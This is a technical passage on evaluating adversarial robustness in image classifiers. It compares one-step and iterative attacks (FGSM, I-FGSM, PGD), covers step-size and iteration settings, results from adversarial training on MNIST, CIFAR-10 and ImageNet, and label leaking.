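Other results from Liu and colleagues show that the drop in accuracy between 10 and 30 iterations depends on the model. On Fashion-MNIST, the accuracy of ATDA, which trains on one-step examples with a modified loss, fell from 56.8% to 49.1%. The training method that Liu and colleagues propose fell from 70.7% to 66.0%, while the classifier trained with 30 iterations hardly changed, from 71.1% to 70.8%. A tester who stopped at 10 iterations would have found the proposed method about level with the iteratively trained classifier, but at 30 iterations it was nearly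 five points behind.

In one case, on MNIST, accuracy rose slightly with more iterations, from 93.39% to 93.51%. This can happen because changing the step size changes the path each image takes, so some images that fooled the model after 10 coarse steps may not fool it after 30 fine ones. The tester can avoid this by counting an image as misclassified if either run fools the model.

The sweep does not show whether longer travel would have lowered accuracy further, because it kept the travel fixed. In a second experiment in the same paper, Liu and colleagues fixed the step size at $\epsilon/10$ and measured accuracy after each of 10 steps. Most of the fall in the iteratively trained classifiers' accuracy came in about the first six steps. This does not show that the attack had converged, because no pixel can have moved by more than $0.6\epsilon$ by then. The curve mainly shows how accuracy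 falls as the allowed change grows, and it ends at step 10, the first step at which a pixel can reach the full change of $\epsilon$.

### An iterative attack weaker than FGSM

In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, a study of classifiers for computer security, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) tried to explain why PGD had done less damage than FGSM in their earlier work. One of their models was a small neural network trained on the UNSW-NB15 dataset to separate normal network traffic from attacks. They rescaled the tabular inputs so that each feature had a standard deviation of 1. They then ran PGD for 10 steps at each of five step sizes and averaged the model's accuracy over epsilons from 0 to 0.30. A higher average means a weaker attack.

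| Attack | Step size | Maximum travel | Travel ÷ 0.30 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | epsilon | epsilon | 1 | 0.713 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.776 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.761 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.724 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.67 | 0.679 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.10 | 1.00 | 3.33 | 0.674 |

PGD was weaker than FGSM only at the three step sizes too small to move an input value by a total of 0.30. With steps of 0.01, no value can move by more than 0.10, so an attack that starts from the original input gives the same result at every epsilon above 0.10. That includes six of the ten epsilons in the average. FGSM, in contrast, always moves each value by the full epsilon.

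Ten steps of 0.01 can change a pixel by at most 0.10, so the attack can reach the epsilon limit only when epsilon is 0.10 or less. Rajhans and Khawarev give the opposite explanation. They argue that at small epsilons the steps overshoot the limit and clipping then keeps the attack from reaching it, but clipping places an overshooting value exactly on the limit. They also write that the ten steps add up to epsilon when epsilon is 0.30, but they add up to only a third of it.

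They also attribute the effect to tabular data rescaled in this way, but the condition $k\alpha \ge \epsilon$ applies to any input, and the same 10 steps of 0.01 would fall just as short on MNIST. They recommend setting the step size to $\epsilon/k$ separately for each epsilon. The total travel would then be exactly epsilon, so an input value could reach the limit only if every step moved it in the same direction.

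If an iterative attack does worse than FGSM, the tester should first check the settings. The tester should compute $k\alpha/\epsilon$ for the largest epsilon in the test, with $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$ both in the units the code uses.

### The best step size depends on the model

Even when the attack has enough travel, the step size affects how many errors it finds. Large steps make pixels alternate around a peak in the loss, as in the one-pixel example, while small steps use up iterations before the image has moved far. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) compares six step sizes from $\epsilon$ down to $\epsilon/75$ on MNIST and CIFAR-10, concentrating on large epsilons. Each attack ran for 150 iterations, so even the smallest step allowed a travel of $2\epsilon$. The paper plots accuracy against the number of iterations, using the best of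 ten random starts for each step size. For the per-pixel limit, $\epsilon/10$ did best on average.

Doldo and colleagues got relatively good results with a larger step of $\epsilon/4$, but note that it was not the best choice for every model they tested. Testers have disagreed on how much the step size matters even for a single model. Mądry and colleagues chose 20 steps of 2/255 for their strongest CIFAR-10 test because other settings did not lower accuracy significantly. *WITCHcraft* (2019) later tried a range of step sizes in a 40-step attack on the CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues' public challenge, and found that a better-tuned step improved on their results. These differences are much smaller than the error from steps that add up to too little distance, but they can affect which of two similar defences appears stronger.

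### The step at which each image fails

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* records the first PGD step that changes the model's prediction for each image. It tests three small Fashion-MNIST networks, one trained on clean images and two on a mixture of clean and PGD images, with epsilons of 0.1 and 0.2. For each network, it runs the attack on 3,000 correctly classified images, with one random start per image.

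At an epsilon of 0.1, the clean-trained network typically failed after the first step, when no pixel had changed by more than a quarter of epsilon. Almost any setting would have shown that this network was vulnerable. The network trained at 0.1 failed early on some images and only after many steps on others. The network trained at 0.2 classified many images correctly through all 20 steps.

If the attack is still causing new errors in its last few steps, a larger $k$ would probably cause more. The study's reason for treating 20 steps as sufficient is that the average loss had levelled off by then. Level accuracy would be stronger evidence, because the average loss can stay almost constant while the loss on a few images is still rising towards an error.

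The study also argues that average loss is a poor measure of robustness, but its evidence does not support this because it compares results at two different epsilons. The two adversarially trained networks ended with similar losses, 0.388 and 0.440, although one kept 8.4% accuracy at an epsilon of 0.2 and the other kept 68.2%. But the losses come from attacks at an epsilon of 0.1, where the two accuracies were also similar, at 73.0% and 75.3%.

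Recording the first step at which the model misclassifies each image lets the tester calculate accuracy for every smaller number of iterations from a single run. If an image counts as misclassified from that step on, even when the model later classifies it correctly, accuracy after $k$ steps is the share of all test images that the model classified correctly at the start and at every step up to $k$.

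Published results do not point to one sufficient value of $k$. Doldo and colleagues attacked three defended CIFAR-10 models and found that raising the maximum from 500 to 1,000 steps changed the measured accuracy by at most one image in 10,000. Seven steps were too few for the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, whose accuracy was 4.2 points lower with 20 steps. Further steps become useless once the attack enters a cycle, and that point also varies. Among the images that survived the attacks by Doldo and colleagues, half had entered a cycle by step 33 on one model, step 40 on another and step 442 on the third.

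### A procedure for finding the settings

The tester can find suitable settings on a random sample of about 1,000 test images before running the final attack on all of them.

1. **Fix epsilon.** Use the value in the claim under test, such as 0.3 on MNIST or 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and make sure that epsilon and the step size are on the same scale as the pixels in the code.
2. **Sweep the step size.** Try $\epsilon/2$, $\epsilon/4$, $\epsilon/10$ and $\epsilon/25$, with 100 iterations each. The travel is then at least four times epsilon, enough to cross the range from a random start. Record the first step at which each image fails.
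3. **Double the number of iterations.** Continue each run to 200 steps, then 400, until a doubling produces no new failures or only one or two. Keep the step size fixed. If the code computes it as $2.5\,\epsilon/k$, each doubling also halves the step, and the tester cannot tell which change had an effect.
4. **Plot accuracy against $k$.** Draw one curve for each step size, with the number of iterations on a logarithmic scale so that each doubling takes up the same width. A curve that is still falling at its right-hand end needs more iterations. Small steps often start slowly and overtake larger ones later, so the tester should choose the step size from the end of the curves.
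5. **Run the attack on the full test set.** Use the step size and number of iterations that gave the lowest accuracy, and report both along with epsilon and the starting point. Any image that fooled the model in an earlier run also counts as an error.

With four step sizes and 400 iterations, the sweep computes at most 1.6 million gradients, the same number as 160 iterations on the full test set. Stopping each run at its first success reduces that number. A flat curve means the attack has stopped finding new errors at these settings, which can also happen when the model's gradients are misleading.

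## The same models under one-step and iterative attack

A test of one-step training needs two networks of the same design, one trained only on clean images and one trained on one-step adversarial images. The tester attacks both networks with FGSM and then with I-FGSM. The network trained on clean images is the control, which shows how much accuracy each attack leaves without a defence. In the early comparisons, the adversarially trained network was far more accurate than the control under a one-step attack, but it lost most or all of that advantage under I-FGSM.

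### ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues ran the first large comparison in 2016, using the ImageNet classifier Inception v3. In each training batch of 32 images, they replaced 16 with one-step adversarial versions and gave these 0.3 times the weight of clean images in the loss. They drew a new epsilon for every altered image, between 0 and 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, because networks trained at a single epsilon became robust only at that value.

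They trained with the one-step least-likely-class method, which takes a single step of size epsilon towards the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability. They avoided FGSM because a network trained and tested with it classified more attacked images correctly (88.7% at an epsilon of 8) than clean ones (76.6%), an effect they named label leaking.

The table gives the share of the 50,000 validation images that each network classified correctly, in per cent.

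| Attack in the test | Training | Clean | Epsilon 2 | Epsilon 4 | Epsilon 8 | Epsilon 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, least likely class | clean images | 78.4 | 30.8 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| One-step, least likely class | one-step | 77.6 | 73.5 | 74.0 | 74.5 | 73.9 |
| I-FGSM | clean images | 78.3 | 31.4 | 28.1 | 26.4 | 25.9 |
| I-FGSM | one-step | 77.4 | 30.0 | 25.2 | 23.5 | 23.2 |
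| Iterative, least likely class | clean images | 78.3 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Iterative, least likely class | one-step | 77.4 | 29.1 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

At an epsilon of 8, one-step adversarial training raised accuracy under the one-step attack from 27.2% to 74.5%, about three points below clean accuracy. Under ten steps of I-FGSM at the same epsilon, the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one, with 23.5% against 26.4%. With 50,000 images, the choice of test images can't explain a difference of 2.9 points. However, each row describes a single network, and another training run might have reversed the order. Under the iterative attack aimed at the least likely class, the adversarially trained network did slightly better, with 3.0% against 1.8%.

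An attack succeeds if it causes any wrong answer, so the lowest accuracy measured for each network is the best available upper bound on its robust accuracy. At an epsilon of 8, the trained network's robust accuracy was therefore at most 3.0%, and the one-step test overestimated it by more than 71 percentage points.

Kurakin and colleagues also varied the number of filters in each layer from half to twice the usual number. The largest adversarially trained networks were almost as accurate under one-step attack as on clean images, but no network of any size came close to its clean accuracy under iterative attack. A developer who used only the one-step test would have concluded that a bigger network nearly solves the problem.

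They also tried training on images made with the iterative attack, but this took a lot of computation, lowered accuracy on clean images and produced no robustness. They suspected that robustness would require much larger models. A year later, Mądry and colleagues got this kind of training to work on the smaller images of MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### MNIST

Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, ran the comparison on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with ResNets, deep networks in which each block of layers adds a correction to its own input. Their basic training recipe followed Kurakin and colleagues. Half of each batch of 128 images were one-step least-likely-class images, with a random epsilon of up to 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10.

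Na and colleagues added a third test, the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that makes the model err. It minimises the sum of two terms. One falls below zero once the model gives a wrong answer, and the other penalises any pixel change above a threshold. On MNIST, they ran up to 2,000 steps for each of 240 combinations of settings, or up to 480,000 gradients per image, compared with about 80 for I-FGSM. Because the attack required so much computation, they ran it on only 100 images, ten from each class, and counted those whose smallest successful change was larger than epsilon.

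The MNIST results, for 20-layer networks at an epsilon of 0.3, are in per cent except in the last column.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | I-FGSM | Iterative, least likely class | Carlini-Wagner, images out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 99.6 | 10.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| One-step | 99.6 | 94.5 | 60.2 | 89.0 | 46 |
| One-step with bidirectional loss | 99.5 | 96.2 | 88.5 | 97.2 | 81 |
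| One-step with pivot loss | 99.5 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 96.9 | 82 |

One-step adversarial training helped much more here than on ImageNet. The trained network kept 60.2% accuracy under the iterative attack, which reduced the undefended network's accuracy to zero. Its 94.5% accuracy under FGSM still overstated its robustness by at least 34 points.

Even 60.2% is probably an overestimate. Na and colleagues set the number of iterations with the formula from Kurakin and colleagues, which at an epsilon of 0.3 gives the attack few steps beyond those needed to move a pixel by the full 0.3. The Carlini-Wagner result of 46 images out of 100 is consistent with this. Its margin of error is about ten points, which puts the figure for the whole test set between 36% and 56%.

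Aiming the iterative attack at the least likely class made it much stronger on ImageNet but weaker on this MNIST network, where accuracy was 89.0% under the targeted version and 60.2% under the plain one. With only ten digits, the least likely class may be the hardest one to reach. The network had also trained on images aimed at that class. A tester who ran only the targeted version would have missed most of the errors that the plain version caused.

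The last two rows of the table come from a method that Na and colleagues proposed. They kept each clean image in the batch alongside its altered version and added a loss term that penalises differences between the values the network computes for the two images just before its final probabilities. Training moves both sets of values towards each other in the bidirectional version, but moves only the altered image's values in the pivot version. Accuracy under I-FGSM rose to almost 89% in both versions, even though training included no iterative images.

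Training on a randomised one-step attack was less effective. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network for 100 epochs (passes through the training set) on images from R+FGSM, which changes every pixel by a small random amount before computing the gradient and taking the FGSM step. The network classified over 90% of R+FGSM images correctly, but only 18.0% of images attacked with 20 steps of PGD.

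### CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, Na and colleagues trained 110-layer networks with several methods. Epsilons in this table are in units of 1/255, and the last two columns again show the number of images out of 100.

| Training | Clean | FGSM, 2 | FGSM, 16 | I-FGSM, 2 | I-FGSM, 4 | Carlini-Wagner, 2 | Carlini-Wagner, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 92.3 | 86.0 | 95.2 | 59.4 | 9.2 | 25 | 4 |
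| One-step with pivot loss | 92.3 | 81.6 | 91.6 | 64.1 | 20.9 | 32 | 7 |
| Ensemble | 92.3 | 84.1 | 72.9 | 63.5 | 21.1 | 24 | 6 |
| Cascade | 92.3 | 82.6 | 66.7 | 69.3 | 33.4 | 20 | 5 |
| Ensemble with pivot loss | 91.3 | 77.6 | 54.5 | 66.8 | 38.3 | 38 | 16 |
| Cascade with pivot loss | 91.5 | 82.4 | 69.1 | 73.5 | 42.5 | 27 | 15 |

The only epsilon with results for both FGSM and I-FGSM is 2, a quarter of the usual limit. At that epsilon, the one-step-trained network had 86.0% accuracy under FGSM and 59.4% under I-FGSM, which took only two or three steps according to the formula. At an epsilon of 4, five steps of I-FGSM reduced its accuracy to 9.2%.

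The same network scored 95.2% under FGSM at an epsilon of 16, higher than both its score at an epsilon of 2 and its clean accuracy. Robust accuracy can only stay level or fall as epsilon grows, because every change allowed at 2 is also allowed at 16. The I-FGSM images made at an epsilon of 4 are also valid attacks at 16, so the network's robust accuracy at 16 was at most 9.2%, and FGSM overestimated it by at least 86 points. For the same reason, robust accuracy at the standard epsilon of 8/255 was also at most 9.2%.

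For the control, Na and colleagues attacked 20-layer networks at an epsilon of 16. The undefended network's accuracy was 12.2% under FGSM and 0.0% under I-FGSM. The network trained on one-step adversarial examples scored 81.5% under FGSM, almost 70 points higher, but also scored 0.0% under I-FGSM.

Two of the training methods in the CIFAR-10 table use images from other networks. Ensemble adversarial training, which Tramèr and colleagues introduced, uses one-step adversarial images made on other, fixed networks as well as on the network in training. Because the other networks are fixed, the network in training cannot lower its loss by weakening the attacks generated from them. Na and colleagues used two undefended networks for this purpose, one with 20 layers and one with 110.

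Their cascade method uses an already defended network to help train a new one. They made I-FGSM images on the network they had trained with pivot loss, at every whole-number epsilon from 1 to 16, and mixed these with one-step images made on the new network during training. The new network thus saw iterative images, but they didn't have to run the iterative attack on it at every update. They started both networks from the same initial weights because I-FGSM produces more similar changes on networks that share a starting point.

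Under I-FGSM at an epsilon of 4, ensemble training raised accuracy from 9.2% to 21.1%, and cascade training raised it to 33.4%. Adding pivot loss to cascade training raised it to 42.5%, the highest in the table, with a drop of 0.8 points in clean accuracy. The plain one-step-trained network had the lowest accuracy under I-FGSM but the highest under FGSM at an epsilon of 16.

However, under the Carlini-Wagner attack at an epsilon of 4, the plain cascade network classified only 5 of 100 images correctly, against 4 for the one-step-trained network. At an epsilon of 2, it did slightly worse than the one-step-trained network, with 20 correct against 25. These samples are small, but a fall from 33.4% to about 5% is far larger than the margin of error. Cascade training may have made the network resistant to I-FGSM with these particular settings, much as one-step training had made its network resistant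 to FGSM. The two combinations with pivot loss classified 15 and 16 images correctly, so some of their improvement was real.

Na and colleagues varied the weight of the pivot loss when training 20-layer CIFAR-10 networks and found that a larger weight raised accuracy under iterative attack but lowered clean accuracy. Training failed at weights above 0.3.

### Attack images from another network

Black-box attackers can make adversarial images on a substitute network. Kurakin and colleagues had found that iterative images transfer less well to other networks than FGSM images. Between two undefended Inception v3 networks with different initial weights, 56% to 58% of the successful FGSM images also fooled the other network. The figure was 41% to 46% for I-FGSM and 13% to 15% for the iterative least-likely-class attack. They concluded that a network that fails under white-box iterative attack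 still has some indirect protection against black-box attacks.

Na and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 this protection depends on how the attacker trains the substitute. They made adversarial images on 20-layer networks at an epsilon of 16 and tested them on other 20-layer networks with different initial weights. The table shows the target's percentage accuracy on these images.

| Attack | Substitute network | Undefended target | One-step-trained target |
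|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | undefended | 16.2 | 66.7 |
| FGSM | one-step-trained | 31.6 | 82.7 |
| I-FGSM | undefended | 2.7 | 55.8 |
| I-FGSM | one-step-trained | 60.1 | 28.5 |

I-FGSM images transferred readily between networks trained in the same way, and much less so between networks trained differently. Images made with an undefended substitute would reduce the one-step-trained target's accuracy to 55.8%, while images made with a one-step-trained substitute would reduce it to 28.5%. Na and colleagues also found that the pixel changes from two one-step-trained networks resembled each other more than they resembled those from an undefended network.

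With FGSM, by contrast, images made on the one-step-trained substitute were weaker against both targets, including the undefended one. One-step training had therefore made the network a poor source of FGSM images, so resistance to such images cannot fully explain its high score under direct FGSM attack.

For deeper networks, training the substitute the same way as the target no longer helped. The one-step-trained 110-layer target kept 70.5% accuracy on I-FGSM images from an undefended network and 73.2% on images from another one-step-trained network. Images from an ensemble-trained network were the most damaging, reducing its accuracy to 27.9%. Na and colleagues suggest that deeper networks have more freedom to reach different solutions even when trained the same way. Testers who must rely on substitutes should therefore try several, trained in different ways. Even the best substitute here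 produced a far weaker attack than the white-box one, which reduced accuracy to 9.2% at a quarter of the epsilon.

### Larger networks, and networks trained on PGD

The ImageNet experiments left open whether one-step adversarial training might work with a large enough network. Mądry and colleagues tested this in 2017 by comparing two ResNets on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. One had the usual number of filters, and the other had ten times as many in most layers. They trained each network in three ways and attacked each resulting model with FGSM and PGD.

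| Training | Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | usual width | 92.7 | 27.5 | 0.8 |
| Clean images | ten times wider | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 |
| FGSM | usual width | 87.4 | 90.9 | 0.0 |
| FGSM | ten times wider | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| PGD | usual width | 79.4 | 51.7 | 43.7 |
| PGD | ten times wider | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 |

Widening the FGSM-trained network raised its accuracy under FGSM from 90.9% to 95.1% but left its accuracy under PGD at 0.0%. Both FGSM-trained networks did slightly worse under PGD than their undefended counterparts. They also failed more completely than the networks of Na and colleagues, possibly because Na and colleagues kept clean images in every batch and varied epsilon.

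PGD training produced the opposite pattern. The wide PGD-trained network scored 39 points lower under FGSM than the FGSM-trained one, but kept 45.8% accuracy under PGD. Its accuracy was still about ten points lower under PGD than under FGSM. A gap of that size can be expected even in a robust network, because an attack with 20 gradient steps finds errors that a one-step attack misses.

Mądry and colleagues also trained MNIST networks of increasing size at an epsilon of 0.3. The smallest had two convolutional layers with two and four filters, and they repeatedly doubled the network size, up to 16 times the original. The smallest networks failed to learn from PGD images and gave every image the same label. Such a network scores about 11% on clean images and under both FGSM and I-FGSM, because no attack can change its answer. A small gap between accuracy under the two attacks is therefore a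 good sign only when accuracy under the iterative attack is high.

### A retest of two cheaper defences

After 2017, developers looked for ways to match the robustness of iterative training with only the computation of one-step training. *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Khalil and Khreishah, 2020) retested two such methods. One was ATDA, whose modified loss pushes the model's outputs on clean and FGSM images towards the same distribution. The other was Free adversarial training, which uses each batch several times in a row and computes the gradients for the weights and the pixel changes in the same backward pass.

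The MNIST attack used an epsilon of 0.3 and 40 steps of epsilon/10. The CIFAR-10 attack used an epsilon of 8/255 and 20 steps of epsilon/4. In both attacks the steps add up to at least four times epsilon, so insufficient total step length cannot explain any of the high scores.

| Training | MNIST clean | MNIST FGSM | MNIST I-FGSM | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 FGSM | CIFAR-10 I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
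| Clean images | 98.84 | 4.46 | 0.94 | 91.74 | 17.89 | 5.56 |
| Free | 98.72 | 95.94 | 1.56 | 73.96 | 48.96 | 38.68 |
| ATDA | 97.55 | 96.37 | 42.34 | 89.11 | 65.77 | 8.02 |
| SIM | 99.00 | 96.57 | 92.55 | 77.21 | 54.12 | 43.69 |
| I-FGSM | 99.01 | 96.56 | 93.83 | 80.83 | 56.32 | 46.77 |
| PGD | 99.01 | 97.03 | 94.04 | 81.08 | 56.08 | 46.73 |

On MNIST, all five defended networks had between 95.9% and 97.1% accuracy under FGSM, which gave no reason to prefer one to another. Under I-FGSM, their accuracy ranged from 1.56% to 94.04%, and the network with Free training did hardly better than the undefended one.

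The two methods that need less computation ranked in the opposite order on CIFAR-10 from MNIST. Free training kept 38.68% under I-FGSM, about eight points less than iterative training, while ATDA fell to 8.02% despite having the highest FGSM score of all. Liu and colleagues argue that Free training moves pixels by the full epsilon each time and so rarely produces images from the interior of the allowed range. That alone does not explain why Free training worked so much better on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. The far larger epsilon on MNIST may have contributed, because a single linear approximation has to hold over almost ten times the distance.

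The ATDA paper had reported good results under iterative attack, but Liu and colleagues point out that its CIFAR-10 test used an epsilon of 4/255. At that limit, the loss is close enough to linear that FGSM and iterative attacks find similar images, and even plain FGSM training keeps over 49% accuracy under PGD. A small epsilon can therefore make a one-step defence look sound even under a correctly set up iterative attack.

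ATDA's accuracy on MNIST also depended heavily on the attack's settings. It was 73.97% under 30 steps of epsilon/30 and 42.34% under 40 steps of epsilon/10, a setting that allows four times as much total movement. The classifier was apparently the same in both experiments, since the FGSM score is 96.37% in each. On Fashion-MNIST, the same change of settings lowered ATDA's accuracy from 49.41% to 25.81%.

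Lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, raised ATDA's accuracy under FGSM slightly, to 98.03%, but reduced its accuracy under the 30-step attack from 73.97% to 19.91%. Liu and colleagues reason that a lower rate should bring training closer to minimizing the loss, and that minimizing the loss therefore does not make a model resistant to iterative attacks.

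SIM is their own method, so they had an interest in showing that competing methods fail. They also used their own reimplementation of Free training. SIM takes one small step per epoch, starting from the previous epoch's altered image, which spreads an iterative attack over training. In their tests it stayed within about four points of iterative training under I-FGSM and took less than a quarter of the time on CIFAR-10.

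### Why MNIST flatters defences

Several defences did much better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, although the MNIST perturbation limit is almost ten times as large. This is because most pixels in MNIST images are pure black or white. Tramèr and colleagues report that in an average MNIST image, over 80% of the pixels are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8.

Suppose a model first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1. An attacker with an epsilon of 0.3 can raise a black pixel from 0 to 0.3, but rounding turns it back into 0. The attacker can change a pixel's rounded value only by pushing it across 0.5, so the pixel must start between 0.2 and 0.8. About 47 of the 784 pixels in an average image fall in that range. Rounding removes the attacker's changes to all the other pixels, and the digit itself looks almost the same after rounding.

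Tramèr and colleagues put this rounding step in front of a network without adversarial training. Under white-box I-FGSM at an epsilon of 0.3, its accuracy was at least 88.6%, about the same as the 88.9% that Na and colleagues reached with one-step training and pivot loss. The PGD-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues kept 91.8% accuracy under 100 steps from one random start and 89.3% with 20 restarts. These results come from different networks and attack settings, so a difference of one or two points between them means little.

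Anyone who repeats the rounding experiment has to alter the attack. The gradient of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere, so the sign of every pixel's gradient is zero and plain I-FGSM returns the original image. The measured accuracy under attack would then equal the clean accuracy. The usual fix is to compute the gradient as if there were no rounding step.

Adversarial training on MNIST seems to produce the same trick. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their PGD-trained network had learned to threshold the pixels. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) likewise concludes that this network does little better than simple rounding, and adds that it is highly vulnerable to attacks limited in a different way, such as by the number of pixels changed.

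Changes that do not fool people can also easily defeat the protection. Tramèr and colleagues rotated the digits by 20 degrees before running I-FGSM. Both the rounding model and the network of Mądry and colleagues fell to 65% accuracy, although they misclassified fewer than 5% of the rotated digits without an attack. Also flipping five random pixels per image brought both below 50%. A rotation breaks the per-pixel limit, so these results do not contradict the accuracies measured at 0.3, but they show that those accuracies are poor predictors of accuracy under slightly different attacks.

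Rounding can also keep a model's label the same when it should change. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes an MNIST model that applies a threshold to every pixel and so withstands changes of up to about 0.5. Within that limit, an attacker can alter an image until people read it as a different digit. The altered image is identical to the original after thresholding, so the model confidently gives it the old label.

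Passing I-FGSM only on MNIST is therefore weak evidence that a defence works on other images. Failing on MNIST is more informative, because a defence that fails there has done worse than a rounding step that requires no training.

### One-step training in 2026

One-step training can now produce models that withstand iterative attack better than the early results suggested. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained the same ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with more than twenty methods, most of them one-step, and averaged three runs of each. Plain FGSM training kept 42.5% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD, whereas the FGSM-trained networks of Mądry and colleagues had kept none.

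Part of the explanation is how Pan and Yao chose which version of each network to test. They set aside 1,000 training images, measured accuracy on them under ten steps of PGD throughout training, and kept the version with the highest accuracy. If a network suddenly lost its robustness late in training, they tested a version from before that happened. They also averaged the weights over many updates and softened the training labels, which may have helped.

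Free training, which failed on MNIST in 2020, did well on CIFAR-10 in this benchmark, with 48.8% under 50 steps of PGD. FGSM training from a random start also worked better than on MNIST, averaging 48.3%, but with a standard deviation of 5.3 points over the three runs.

The best one-step methods now do about as well as iterative training on this test. LIET, a one-step method that removes label information during training, kept 56.0% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD. PGD training with averaged weights kept 54.2% and took more than two and a half times as long. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of stronger attacks, PGD training was slightly ahead, with 50.5% to LIET's 50.0%.

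The gap between accuracy under one-step and iterative attack has shrunk accordingly. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that its one-step training method reaches 68.44% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under FGSM and 59.33% under 50 steps of PGD. It reports 66.28% and 55.41% for TDAT, an earlier one-step method. These gaps of 9 to 11 points are similar to the one Mądry and colleagues found in their PGD-trained networks, and far smaller than the 95 points they found after FGSM training.

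One-step training can still fail completely, and the same recipe may succeed in one run and fail in the next. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) follows Pan and Yao's protocol with a one-step method whose basic form collapsed in half of its runs. With an added safeguard, the method did not collapse in any of its four runs on CIFAR-10 and averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as PGD training.

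## Why one-step training defeats the one-step attack

A network trained on one-step images can classify almost every FGSM image correctly and still fail on almost every I-FGSM image. Researchers have proposed two explanations. The first is label leaking, in which the network learns to recover the correct label from the changes FGSM makes, because FGSM uses that label to compute them. The second is that training curves the loss around each image until a single gradient no longer points to the changes that would fool the network. Both can happen in the same network, and accuracy on FGSM images alone is not enough to tell which is responsible.

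### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues say an image's label has leaked if the network classifies the attacked image correctly when the attack used the true label, but misclassifies it when the attack did not. They believe label leaking happens because FGSM changes images in a simple, predictable way that a network trained on FGSM images can learn to recognise.

The table gives the percentage accuracy of two ImageNet networks, each trained and tested with the same attack. Epsilons are on the 0 to 255 scale.

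| Attack in training and test | Clean | Epsilon 2 | Epsilon 4 | Epsilon 8 | Epsilon 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 88.7 | 87.0 |
| One-step, least likely class | 77.3 | 72.8 | 73.1 | 73.4 | 72.0 |

At an epsilon of 8, FGSM raised accuracy by 12.1 points. At least 6,050 of the 50,000 images therefore went from misclassified to correctly classified when attacked.

Kurakin and colleagues advise against testing with FGSM or other attacks that use the true label, and suggest using the class that the network considers most likely instead. If the network classifies a clean image correctly, that class is the true label, so both versions of FGSM produce the same attacked image. They differ only on images that the network already gets wrong. A tester who counts those images as errors regardless of the attack's result, as the definition of robust accuracy requires, gets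 the same score from both versions. That score cannot exceed clean accuracy, but it may still be far higher than the network's true robust accuracy.

Avoiding the true label can also weaken the test. *Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) found that FGSM with the true label did more damage than one-step attacks aimed at the least likely class or a random class, both on an undefended network and on networks trained with each of the three attacks. The order was reversed on the undefended ImageNet network of Kurakin and colleagues, so a tester should run attacks both with and without the true label.

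I-FGSM also uses the true label, but Kurakin and colleagues found that label leaking disappeared under iterative attack. They tentatively suggest that an iterative attack changes images in more varied and less predictable ways. Each new gradient depends on the changes made in earlier steps, so the final changes no longer follow the sign of one gradient. Testers can therefore keep the true label in I-FGSM.

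Label leaking alone cannot account for high FGSM scores on MNIST. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the adversarially trained MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues described in 2014. The network leaked the most labels at an epsilon of 0.3, but only 79 of 10,000, or 0.8%. Its error was still higher on FGSM images than on clean ones, which is why nobody had noticed the effect.

### Leaking without true labels in training

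Na and colleagues found label leaking even when the adversarial training images were made without the true label. They trained only on images aimed at the least likely class, yet their CIFAR-10 network was more accurate under FGSM at an epsilon of 16/255 than on clean images. This should not happen if label leaking comes from networks learning to recover the true label from FGSM's changes. Na and colleagues argue that label leaking is a natural result of adversarial training.

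To find the cause, Na and colleagues measured the correlation between the gradient at a clean image and the gradient at its FGSM version. In a one-step-trained network, the average correlation over 128 test images became slightly negative at epsilons between about 1/255 and 3/255. Where the correlation is negative, moving further in the original direction tends to lower the loss. A long enough step can end at a lower loss than the clean image had, as FGSM did in the earlier one-pixel example. They also found that gradients at FGSM images closely resembled gradients at images made with the least-likely-class attack, so training against one attack affects the other.

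Na and colleagues offer the negative average only as a possible reason, because it is small and the spread between images is wide. But other results fit it. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (Vivek and Babu, 2020) plots the average loss on FGSM images against epsilon for two CIFAR-10 networks. The loss rose steadily for the PGD-trained network but not for the FGSM-trained one. An accuracy above clean accuracy is therefore a sure sign of a bad test, but it does not prove that the network recovers the label from the changes.

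### A test with random labels

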